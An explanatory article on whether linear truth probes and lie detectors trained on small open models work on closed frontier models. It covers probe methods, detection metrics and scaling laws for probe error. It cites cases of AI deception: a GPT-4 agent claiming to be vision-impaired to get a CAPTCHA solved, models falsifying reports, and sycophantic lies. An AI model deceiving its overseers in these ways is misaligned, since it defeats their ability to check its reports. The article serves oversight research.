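# Whether interpretability findings from small open models hold at frontier scale

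## Truth probes, latent knowledge and the models they are tested on

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information the activations carry. One of their simplest tools is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label, such as whether the statement the model is processing is true. If a probe for truth succeeds, the activations for true and false statements separate along some direction, which researchers call a truth direction.

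Most of the evidence about truth directions comes from open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The models that most need oversight are largely closed. Their developers keep the weights and activations private, generally do not publish the models' sizes, and let outsiders see only the text the models produce. It is therefore unclear whether a finding from a model with a few billion parameters holds at frontier scale, the size and capability of the strongest current models.

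### An overseer who knows less than the model

Suppose a model reviews a patch and reports that it contains no security hole, and the engineer who receives the report cannot check it. If the report is wrong, the model may have missed the hole, or it may have found the hole and reported otherwise, and the text can look the same in both cases. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a real example of a model lying, in which an agent built on GPT-4 claimed to be a vision-impaired human so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The agent had written in its scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot, so a reader of the scratchpad could catch the lie. When the scratchpad is missing or misleading, an overseer needs another way to detect the model's latent knowledge, meaning information the model holds internally whether or not its answers reveal it.

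An experiment on latent knowledge has to compare a model's answers with its activations while it answered, so researchers need access to those activations. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, worked around the lack of access to Gemini, Google's closed model, by replaying Gemini's transcripts through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and training probes on GLM's activations. This method can detect deception that is visible to a second model reading the transcript, but not a fact represented only in Gemini's activations, because it does not use them.

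### How to build a probe

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied them to the truthfulness of language models in 2023.

Experimenters begin with statements labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark generated theirs from templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and kept to simple, uncontroversial facts that the model very likely knows. The wording must not give the label away, or the probe will learn the wording. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, address this with pairs of statements that differ only in the part that decides the label: "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the version with "United States Marine Corps" is false. Experimenters can also check afterwards whether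 the wording gives the label away. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained only on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements did little better than chance on most of the datasets.

Next, the experimenter runs each statement through the model and saves the activations at one layer and one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Most probes use the residual stream, a vector at each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. This vector has 4,096 entries in the smallest model of Meta's original Llama-3 release.

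Researchers choose which layer and token to probe by experiment. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then swapped in, one position at a time, activations saved from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". If a swap moved the model strongly towards answering TRUE, the activation at that position mattered to its answer. One group of such positions covered the end of the statement and its closing punctuation, and Marks and Tegmark then probed that model at the punctuation token in layer 15. Wu and Wei read the last token of the whole prompt, try several layers and keep the best.

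Then comes the direction. Write **x** for a statement's activation vector and **θ** for the direction. The probe's score is the dot product **θ**·**x**: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The simplest choice of direction is the mass-mean direction,

**θ** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻,

where **μ**⁺ is the average activation over the true statements and **μ**⁻ the average over the false ones. For an invented model with only two numbers per activation, let the true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1). The direction is (2, 1). A new statement with activation (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, while the point halfway between the two averages scores 5.5. With the threshold at 5.5, the probe labels the new statement true.

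The usual alternative is logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark point out that if another feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from that feature. The tilted direction can classify the training data very well and still differ from the direction along which the model represents truth.

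The last step is to test the probe on statements it was not trained on. Marks and Tegmark train each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and test it on the other 20%, and also on whole datasets of a different kind. The second test is much harder. Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggests that those probes had learned something correlated with truth in their training data rather than truth itself.

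The engineer with the code review also faces a problem that no held-out split removes. People can label only what they can check, but the engineer wants to use the probe on something people have not checked. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, with simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish a representation of "true" from one of "commonly believed". The two differ in exactly the cases where a model has knowledge its overseer lacks.

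### How to score a detector

In an invented example, a model gives nine answers, four of them lies and five honest, and a detector scores each answer from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely a lie. A truth probe with its sign flipped can serve as such a detector. The lies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the honest answers score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the detector flags an answer.

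| Flag scores above | True positive rate (share of lies flagged) | False positive rate (share of honest answers flagged) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 = 50% | 0 of 5 = 0% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 = 75% | 1 of 5 = 20% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 = 100% | 3 of 5 = 60% | 70% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the detector classifies correctly. At the middle threshold, these shares are 75% and 80%. The measure exists because plain accuracy is misleading when lies are rare. If 5 answers in 100 are lies, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

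AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The four lies and five honest answers in the example form 20 pairs. The lies at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five honest answers, the lie at 0.6 outscores four and the lie at 0.3 outscores two, so the detector ranks 16 of the 20 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.80. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector picks up a real pattern but its scores are reversed, with honest answers tending to score higher than lies. Some papers instead report probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, or 0.20 here.

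A detector with a high AUROC can still be hard to use. In the Gemini replays, the *AgentDecept* probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the positive transcripts, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. At the stricter setting, an overseer would get about 10,000 false alarms per million honest turns and still miss about four in five falsifications. Comparing AUROC between a small model and a large one therefore doesn't show which detector would be more useful to an overseer.

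### The model series

Researchers study the effects of size by comparing models in a series, a set of models that one developer has trained in a similar way at several sizes. Some series isolate those effects better than others.

Pythia allows the cleanest comparison between model sizes. The research group EleutherAI led its development for this kind of study, and Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained every size on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. If a probe result differs between two Pythia models, a difference in training data cannot be the cause. Meta's Llama models offer less control. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the 70-billion-parameter model has a different attention mechanism from the two smaller models released. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used its largest model to improve the smaller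 ones during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so the chat versions are not independent of one another.

In the table, M stands for million parameters and B for billion.

| Series | Developer | Sizes | Largest ÷ smallest | Sizes as given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | about 170 | Biderman and colleagues |
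| Llama-2 | Meta | 7B, 13B, 70B | 10 | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama-3 | Meta | 8B, 70B, 405B | about 50 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | about 147 | Wu and Wei |
| Qwen3.5 (dense base models that Wu and Wei probed) | Alibaba | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | about 12 | Wu and Wei |

Some model series include sizes that their main papers don't list. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses Pythia models of 14M and 31M, and the review *LLMs4All* (2025) gives 1B as the smallest Llama-3 size when later releases are included. Researchers have also worked with Qwen3, the generation between those in the two Qwen rows, and with a few open models near 1 trillion parameters.

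Papers count parameters differently. The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters by name but only about 19 million outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the smaller figure to measure size, while Wu and Wei count all parameters. Comparing models from different series is harder still, because their training data differ as well as their architecture. Llama-3 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, some fifty times as many as any Pythia model. It is the largest model in the table but is behind today's frontier, since Meta judged it comparable to GPT-4 in July 2024 and the leading closed models have improved a great deal since then.

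### Four meanings of "holds at scale"

Authors often use a single sentence to say that their findings may not hold in larger models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, covers Llama and Gemma models from 2B to 9B and lists among its limitations that its claims may not reproduce in larger ones. "Reproduce" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

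1. The direction exists in the larger model.
2. A probe reads it at least as accurately as in the smaller model.
3. The probe works on kinds of data it was not trained on.
4. The direction affects what the model does.

The weakest claim is that such a direction exists, and even this needs qualifying, because there may be no single direction to find. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions that separate deceptive from honest arguments by finding one, projecting it out of the activations, and searching again. It found 20 such directions in a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14B one. Some of that increase may have little to do with deception, because a wider activation vector leaves room for more directions. But a researcher who finds one direction in a larger model may well have found one of dozens, and a different one from the direction described in a smaller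 model.

Probe accuracy on familiar data is the easiest property to measure across a series of models, and Wu and Wei have fitted scaling laws for how probe error falls as models grow.

Accuracy under distribution shift, when a probe is tested on data that differs from its training data, is a separate question. *How High Is 0.6?* gives an example from Marks and Tegmark's results, in which a probe trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" is tested on statements of the form "x is smaller than y". The probe's accuracy was 0.07 on Llama-2-13B, so it misclassified nearly every statement, and 0.55 on the 70B model, which is barely better than chance. Transfer improved greatly with scale in this case, but the larger model's probe still could not be trusted on the new statements.

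Testing the claim about behaviour requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In Llama-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction it finds, and the gap between the two methods at one model size did not predict the gap at the other.

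The four claims are about whether a finding, or the recipe for fitting a new probe, transfers from one model to the next. The probe itself normally does not transfer. The residual stream is 512 numbers wide in the smallest Pythia model and 5,120 in the largest, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Pythia 1B and 1.4B both use 2,048 numbers, but they were trained separately, and nothing makes the hundredth number in one correspond to the hundredth in the other. As Wu and Wei put it, "Each new model needs its own probe."

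Some researchers learn a map between the activations of two models and use it to carry a direction from one to the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) cites this work. But learning such a map normally requires activations from both models, and refitting a probe on the larger model requires that model's activations. Outsiders can do neither on a closed developer's models unless the developer grants access, so they have to rely on trends across open models.

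## Truth directions in small and large models

The idea that truth directions improve with scale comes largely from Marks and Tegmark, who ran the same experiments on Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. They concluded that small models represent surface features of a statement, while larger ones represent something closer to truth. Later studies also found that probes transfer better in more capable models, but that the layer probed, the kind of falsehood and the model's post-training can matter as much as the number of parameters.

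### The Llama-2 comparison

Marks and Tegmark built each of their main datasets from one template on one topic: where cities are, what Spanish words mean, or which of two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine is larger. To vary the structure too, they negated the city and Spanish statements with "not" and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They also borrowed three messier collections, with debatable items such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable". If a model has a single representation of truth, a probe trained on the city statements should work on all of these.

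Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe scores an activation **x** from a new kind of data as **θ**·**x**, where **θ** is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. For held-out statements from the training dataset, it uses **θ**·**Σ**⁻¹**x** instead. The covariance matrix **Σ** records how much the activations vary around their class averages and which entries vary together, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy directions. Suppose activations have two entries that vary independently with variances of 4 and 1, and **θ** is (2, 1). The weights become (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), so the classifier gives more weight to the second entry, although true and false statements differ more in the first. The method therefore keeps **θ** as its truth direction and uses the adjusted weights only for classification. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression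 arrives at the adjusted weights, up to scale, if the data are normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes and the examples are unlimited.

Marks and Tegmark first plotted the three models' activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They combined a dataset of "x is larger than y" statements with one of "x is smaller than y" statements. In the 7B model, the activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated within each dataset, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along a common direction in both datasets.

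They suggest that the directions are opposite because a model may represent a second feature that correlates with truth on one dataset and with falsehood on another. For the city statements, they propose that this feature is "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. A sketch of how this would work uses two numbers per activation, the strength *t* of the truth feature and the strength *a* of the association feature.

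| Statement | Truth feature | Association feature |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China (true) | +*t* | +*a* |
| Beijing is in Peru (false) | −*t* | −*a* |
| Beijing is not in Peru (true) | +*t* | −*a* |
| Beijing is not in China (false) | −*t* | +*a* |

The mass-mean direction is (2*t*, 2*a*) for the plain statements and (2*t*, −2*a*) for the negated ones. Their dot product is 4(*t*² − *a*²). If association is the stronger feature, the product is negative, and a probe trained on plain statements gets the negated ones backwards. If the features are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If truth is stronger, the probe transfers. Training on plain and negated statements together cancels the association feature and leaves (2*t*, 0), the truth feature alone. In these terms, Marks and Tegmark interpret their results as showing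 that *t* grows relative to *a* as models get larger.

Probes trained on one dataset generally worked better on the others in the larger models, and adding each statement's opposite to the training data also improved transfer. At 13B and 70B, every type of probe trained on both kinds of number comparison scored above 95% on the Spanish translations, which differ from the comparisons in both topic and wording.

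Marks and Tegmark tested whether the probes merely detect probable text. The probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to a statement had a correlation with its truth of 0.95 for the Spanish statements but −0.89 for their negations. The city statements showed the same reversal, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. They then trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on the un-negated Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where probable statements were often false, so the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

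This evidence about scale comes from only three models in one series, though. Much of the change happens between 7B and 13B, less than a doubling in size, and it is hard to tell from three models whether size caused it.

### Negation in more capable models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the negation test on more models. They trained four types of probe on plain statements from six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements.

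| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negation (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that some models lack a consistent truth direction, and Llama-2-7B is their clearest case. To choose a layer, they measured how far apart the true and false averages were, relative to the spread within each class. This ratio peaked clearly at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Llama-2-7B it had a clear peak only for the Spanish words. To check whether the probes were creating the direction themselves, they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones. The four probes' AUROCs on animal classes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

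The ordering follows capability more closely than size. Llama-3.1-8B did as well as Llama-2-13B, and probes on Mistral-7B, a model from another developer with about as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, transferred on at least four topics. This is encouraging for extrapolation to frontier models, which are more capable than any of these. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass on a topic while barely beating guessing. They also tested no model larger than 70B and say their hypothesis is untested on more advanced models such as GPT-4.

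Levinstein and Herrmann attributed probes' failures on negation to the probing methods. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, however, the choice of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B's chat version upwards, which suggests that the earlier failures were due more to the models than to the methods.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed a different remedy for negation. They described truth as a two-dimensional subspace, with a general direction that separates true from false whatever the wording and a second that reverses under negation, much like the truth and association features in the sketch. Bao and colleagues left out their probe, which uses both directions, for two reasons. They argue that as models become more capable, the direction learned from plain statements moves closer to the general one, which leaves less for a second direction to correct. They also found that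 the two-dimensional probe scored similarly to a mass-mean probe on Llama-3.1-8B when tested with yes/no questions about a passage, and they noticed the same on other test sets.

Neither reason shows that the second direction is absent. In the sketch, a probe can transfer to negation when *t* is only slightly larger than *a*, even though its direction is still about 45 degrees from pure truth. An AUROC just above 0.5 is compatible with a large component that reverses under negation.

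### Layers, task difficulty and knowledge

Bao and colleagues tested negation at a single layer of each model, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* suggests that results from one layer can be misleading. It reports results for probes trained on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

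The experimenters then measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 0.38 of it and the general truth direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the other. This suggests that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing of a statement rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark found something similar in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated statements about cities started out opposite, then became perpendicular, and lined up in later layers.

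Comparing models of different sizes at one layer each can be misleading, because a small model may separate truth from association later in its layers, or a researcher may probe it at too early a layer. A probe doesn't necessarily transfer best from the layer that separates true and false statements most widely, and in Llama-3.1-8B that layer differed between tasks. *Testing the Limits* reports strong transfer from plain to negated city statements in all four of its models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, so a model doesn't need 13 billion parameters to have a truth direction that also works on negated statements. Both of those models are much smaller than Llama-2-7B, which failed Bao and colleagues' test on every topic. The newer models' training or the choice of layer could explain the difference.

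In all four models, probes trained on simpler statements transferred poorly to harder ones. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but one trained on lists of two cities had only 0.57. Performance fell as soon as the list reached three cities, where checking whether every city matches is no longer enough. Probes trained on arithmetic expressions with two operations also stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on expressions with three.

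Transfer to the harder counting statements was poor in all four models, from 2B to 9B. The experimenters labelled statements by the correct answer without checking how the models would have answered, so some of the failure may come from miscounting rather than a missing truth direction. A frontier model that counts reliably could do better. But the 0.82 result shows that the models held information about the right answer that the simpler probe missed. This matters because an overseer would mostly want to use a probe on claims that take several steps to check.

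The prompt also changed the truth direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it produced a direction that, in the early and middle layers, was almost perpendicular to the one from the bare statement. A comparison between a small and a large model therefore needs to use the same prompt for both and search over layers.

How much a model knows may matter too. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, compared a full linear probe with a single truth axis. The gap between them widened with the share of facts the model could not produce, so one direction captured less of the information in the activations when the model knew less. This could help explain why Bao and colleagues found that capability predicts consistency better than size does. The study also fitted separate truth axes for different categories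 of fact and found similar patterns of angles between them across models. All 91 pairwise comparisons between models were positive, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correction for measurement reliability. The relationships between truth directions may therefore be stable across small models, even though the directions themselves cannot be copied from one model to another.

### When the falsehood is of a different kind

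Statements about city locations and Spanish vocabulary cover only a narrow range of truths. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses statements of five types: true by definition, empirical, logical, true within a work of fiction, and ethical. In the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

Probes trained on the five types failed on two kinds of lie, sycophantic and expectation-inverted, with AUROCs of about 0.55 on both. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a different answer. They counted an answer as a lie if the model switched to the user's choice, which it did 8.5% of the time. For expectation-inverted lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making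 statements about the world. True statements then went against the request, so they labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

The interpretation of the expectation-inverted result depends partly on what a lie detector should detect. The labels in this set are the reverse of the facts, so a detector that responded only to factual falsehood would score near 0, while one that responded only to violated expectations would score near 1. The probes scored 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. The sycophancy failure is harder to attribute to labelling, because the model had given a different answer when nobody was pressing it.

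When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types of truth together, it performed well on each, about as well as the best specialised probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrow ones, and that a probe trained on one type of truth can easily miss the general direction. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

A joint probe can succeed without a shared representation. Suppose factual truth moves activations between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and sycophantic honesty moves them between (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe with direction (1, 0) is perfect on facts and useless on sycophancy. A joint probe with direction (1, 1) is perfect on both, even though the two features are orthogonal. Ying and colleagues also raise the possibility that their general directions are combinations of specific ones. This matters for oversight because there is no reason to expect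 a combined probe to work on a kind of lie missing from its training data. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of lies.

They also looked for the narrow directions by fitting a probe, projecting its direction out of the activations and fitting another. The first direction from the combined data classified every type with at least 85% accuracy. After they removed several shared directions, the remaining ones worked on the type they came from but were close to chance on the rest.

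They could also predict which probes would transfer. The usual measure of similarity between two directions, the cosine of the angle between them, explained 56% of the variation in cross-type AUROC. A version weighted by the covariance **Σ** of the test data explained 98%:

cos_Σ(**w**_A, **w**_B) = **w**_Aᵀ**Σw**_B / (√(**w**_Aᵀ**Σw**_A) · √(**w**_Bᵀ**Σw**_B)).

This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it is not surprising that it tracks transfer closely. Computing it requires activations from the test data and a probe already trained on that kind of data, so it can help explain a failure but cannot predict one on an unknown kind of lie. It does show that nearly perpendicular directions can produce similar scores. The 70B model's activations have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, and two probes can differ greatly in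 the other dimensions with almost no effect on their scores. Claims that two truth directions are "orthogonal" therefore need a transfer test to support them.

Size made little difference to these results. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar pattern of successes and failures. Ying and colleagues also compared base models with their chat versions, using a more strongly regularised probe trained on four of the five types and tested on sycophantic lies.

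| Model | Base version (AUROC) | Chat version (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Going from 8B to 70B improved transfer by at most 0.03, while post-training reduced it by at least 0.12. Post-training also weakened transfer in the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models, but only with the stronger regularisation. Closed frontier models undergo extensive post-training that their developers rarely describe in full, so a trend in parameter count leaves out what may be the larger influence on transfer to sycophantic lies.

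### How a truth direction could form in training

None of these results explains why a model trained to predict text would represent truth at all. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. False statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that registers one can better predict the text that follows. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

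Their toy model isolates this incentive. Each training example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Britain's capital, London". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the number of possible attributes is very large, a model that works out which case it is in improves its prediction of the last attribute by

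H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The gain is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

A one-layer transformer can exploit this. Attention averages information from the first subject and the first attribute. The subject contributes the attribute that the model has memorised for it, and the observed attribute contributes a matching term with the opposite sign. These terms largely cancel if the attribute is correct, so the resulting vector is shorter than when the attribute is wrong. Layer normalisation, a standard step, then rescales every vector to the same length. This amplifies the remaining signal after a true statement, so the model predicts the last attribute confidently, and weakens that signal after a false one. True and false examples become linearly separable only after this rescaling.

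Ravfogel and colleagues trained such a model with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, and the truth direction emerged in two phases. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe for truth still failed. After about 7,500 batches, the probe abruptly began to work, and at roughly the same time the model stopped predicting the correct attribute after a false one. A higher ρ delayed the second phase, which never occurred when there were no false examples.

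The theory from Ravfogel and colleagues predicts that a model must memorise facts before it can represent whether a statement matches them, and that this second phase takes further training. It does not predict that truth directions depend on model size. The two phases appeared in toy models with one to three layers, and in small transformers with two, five and nine layers trained on natural-language facts. The theory fits the gap between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are close in size, since Meta trained the newer generation on several times as much text. The fit is loose, because Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route and do not expect real models to use exactly this circuit. They also trained on one type of fact at a time, so their results provide little evidence about whether larger models develop the more general notion of truth that Marks and Tegmark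 describe.

### Causal tests at different sizes

Among the researchers above, only Marks and Tegmark tested at more than one size, 13B and 70B, whether models use their truth directions. The table shows the effect of adding each probe's direction to false Spanish statements, on their scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model responds as it would to true statements).

| Probe's training data | Logistic regression, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mass-mean, 13B | Mass-mean, 70B |
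|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

How much the effect grows with model size depends on the probe. Averaged over the four sets of factual statements, it rises from 0.20 in the smaller model to 0.58 in the larger one with logistic regression, but only from 0.65 to 0.68 with the mass-mean method. From logistic regression alone, truth directions would seem to matter far more in the larger model. The mass-mean results suggest that the smaller model was already using a similar direction, which logistic regression failed to find.

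The last row gives reason for caution about what that direction represents. A mass-mean direction from nonfactual text, which separates likely endings from unlikely ones, moved the models about as much as the truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark ran all these interventions on the plain Spanish statements, where probability and truth almost coincide. Using the negated Spanish statements would have distinguished the effect of truth from that of probability.

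The place to intervene may also change with model size. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations at the end of the statement, where the 7B and 13B models gather information about the whole sentence. The 70B model did this for the city statements but not for the Spanish ones, which Marks and Tegmark used to measure the effect. Its scores could therefore understate how much it relies on its truth direction.

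Two of the later studies intervened only on 8B models, with mixed results. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete a factual sentence that followed two other sentences. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable when those two were false than when they were true. Adding a multiple of the mass-mean direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how the log-probability of the right answer changed relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one type of truth raised this relative log-probability by 0.05 on average, while the general direction, which classified every type well, lowered it by 0.07. These effects were small, and they were weakest on questions where the model had favoured the wrong answer before steering.

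## How probe error falls with model size and labels

Three Llama-2 models are too few to show how quickly probes improve with size. Wu and Wei, of the University of Washington and Anthropic, published a much larger study in October 2026. They trained probes on 20 base models from five series, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and gave each probe between 32 and one million labelled examples. Probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell as models grew, in every series and on every task. But part of that drop may occur only because larger models know more facts, and probes for some other properties level off or get worse with size.

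### The data and the probes

Existing safety datasets were too easy to reveal a trend. Wu and Wei tested 14 public ones with a classifier based only on which words and word pairs a text contained, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. On half of these datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B trained on just 32 examples reached 0.90 or more, which left little room for a larger model to do better.

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, such as the two statements about Bruce Darnell's military service. The truth dataset covers 37 relations, such as birthplaces and party membership, from Wikidata5M, a public collection of facts. They tested the probes on relations that were entirely absent from the training data, though all the statements came from similar templates.

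They compared a last-token probe, which is a logistic regression on a single layer, with CC++, a probe from Cunningham and colleagues' work on classifiers that guard deployed models. CC++ uses every layer at every token, and an example's score is the highest of its smoothed token scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, CC++ has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584.

### The size law

With one million labels, the error of the CC++ probe on truth fell from 0.18 in the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the 72B one. Wu and Wei fitted a power law to the seven models:

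*E*(*N*) = *A* · *N*⁻ᵅ, with *A* = 0.15 and α = 0.22.

*N* is the number of parameters in billions, so *A* is the predicted error of a 1B model. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Halving the error takes between four and five doublings, or a model about 25 times as large. All seven models are within 0.012 of the fitted line.

The law includes no plateau, and the data showed no sign of one. Wu and Wei also fitted formulas with an error floor, meaning error that neither larger models nor more labels can remove. The best fit put this floor at 0 on five tasks and at most 0.002 on the sixth. The same results look like saturation on an AUROC scale because the score flattens as it approaches its maximum of 1, even though the remaining error keeps shrinking at a steady rate.

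### The label law

With very few labels, every probe is close to chance, an error of 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards the floor that the size law gives for that model. For the CC++ probe, Wu and Wei describe the descent with one more constant:

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) · *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*), with *B* = 3,400.

*D* is the number of labels. The fraction at the end is the share of the gap between chance and the floor that remains. It equals one half when *D* = *B*/√*N*, so larger models need fewer labels to close half of that gap. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the halfway point was about 8,200 labels for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model, even though the larger model's probe has 30 times as many weights to learn.

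Take Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.62 billion parameters, and suppose a team has 10,000 labels.

1. The floor is 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22) ≈ 0.096.
2. *D*√*N* is 10,000 × √7.62 ≈ 27,600.
3. The share of the distance still to cover is 3,400 / (3,400 + 27,600) ≈ 0.11.
4. The predicted error is 0.096 + (0.5 − 0.096) × 0.11 ≈ 0.14.

The real probe did somewhat worse. Its error fell below 0.20 at about 6,200 labels and below 0.15 at about 16,000, so with 10,000 labels it was between the two. The 7B and 32B models are both above the trend, which a single value of *B* for the whole series doesn't capture. Across all 70 combinations of size and label count on Qwen2.5, the law's predictions are typically off by 0.030 (root mean square) and at most by 0.115. Giving each model its own halfway point would cut the typical miss to 0.017, but then the law could not predict the error for a model that nobody had probed.

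The last-token probe follows the same size law with different constants. Its label law has an extra constant because its error falls more gradually as labels are added. The last-token probe has lower error than CC++ when labels are scarce, but on the 32B model CC++ becomes better at about 9,100 labels.

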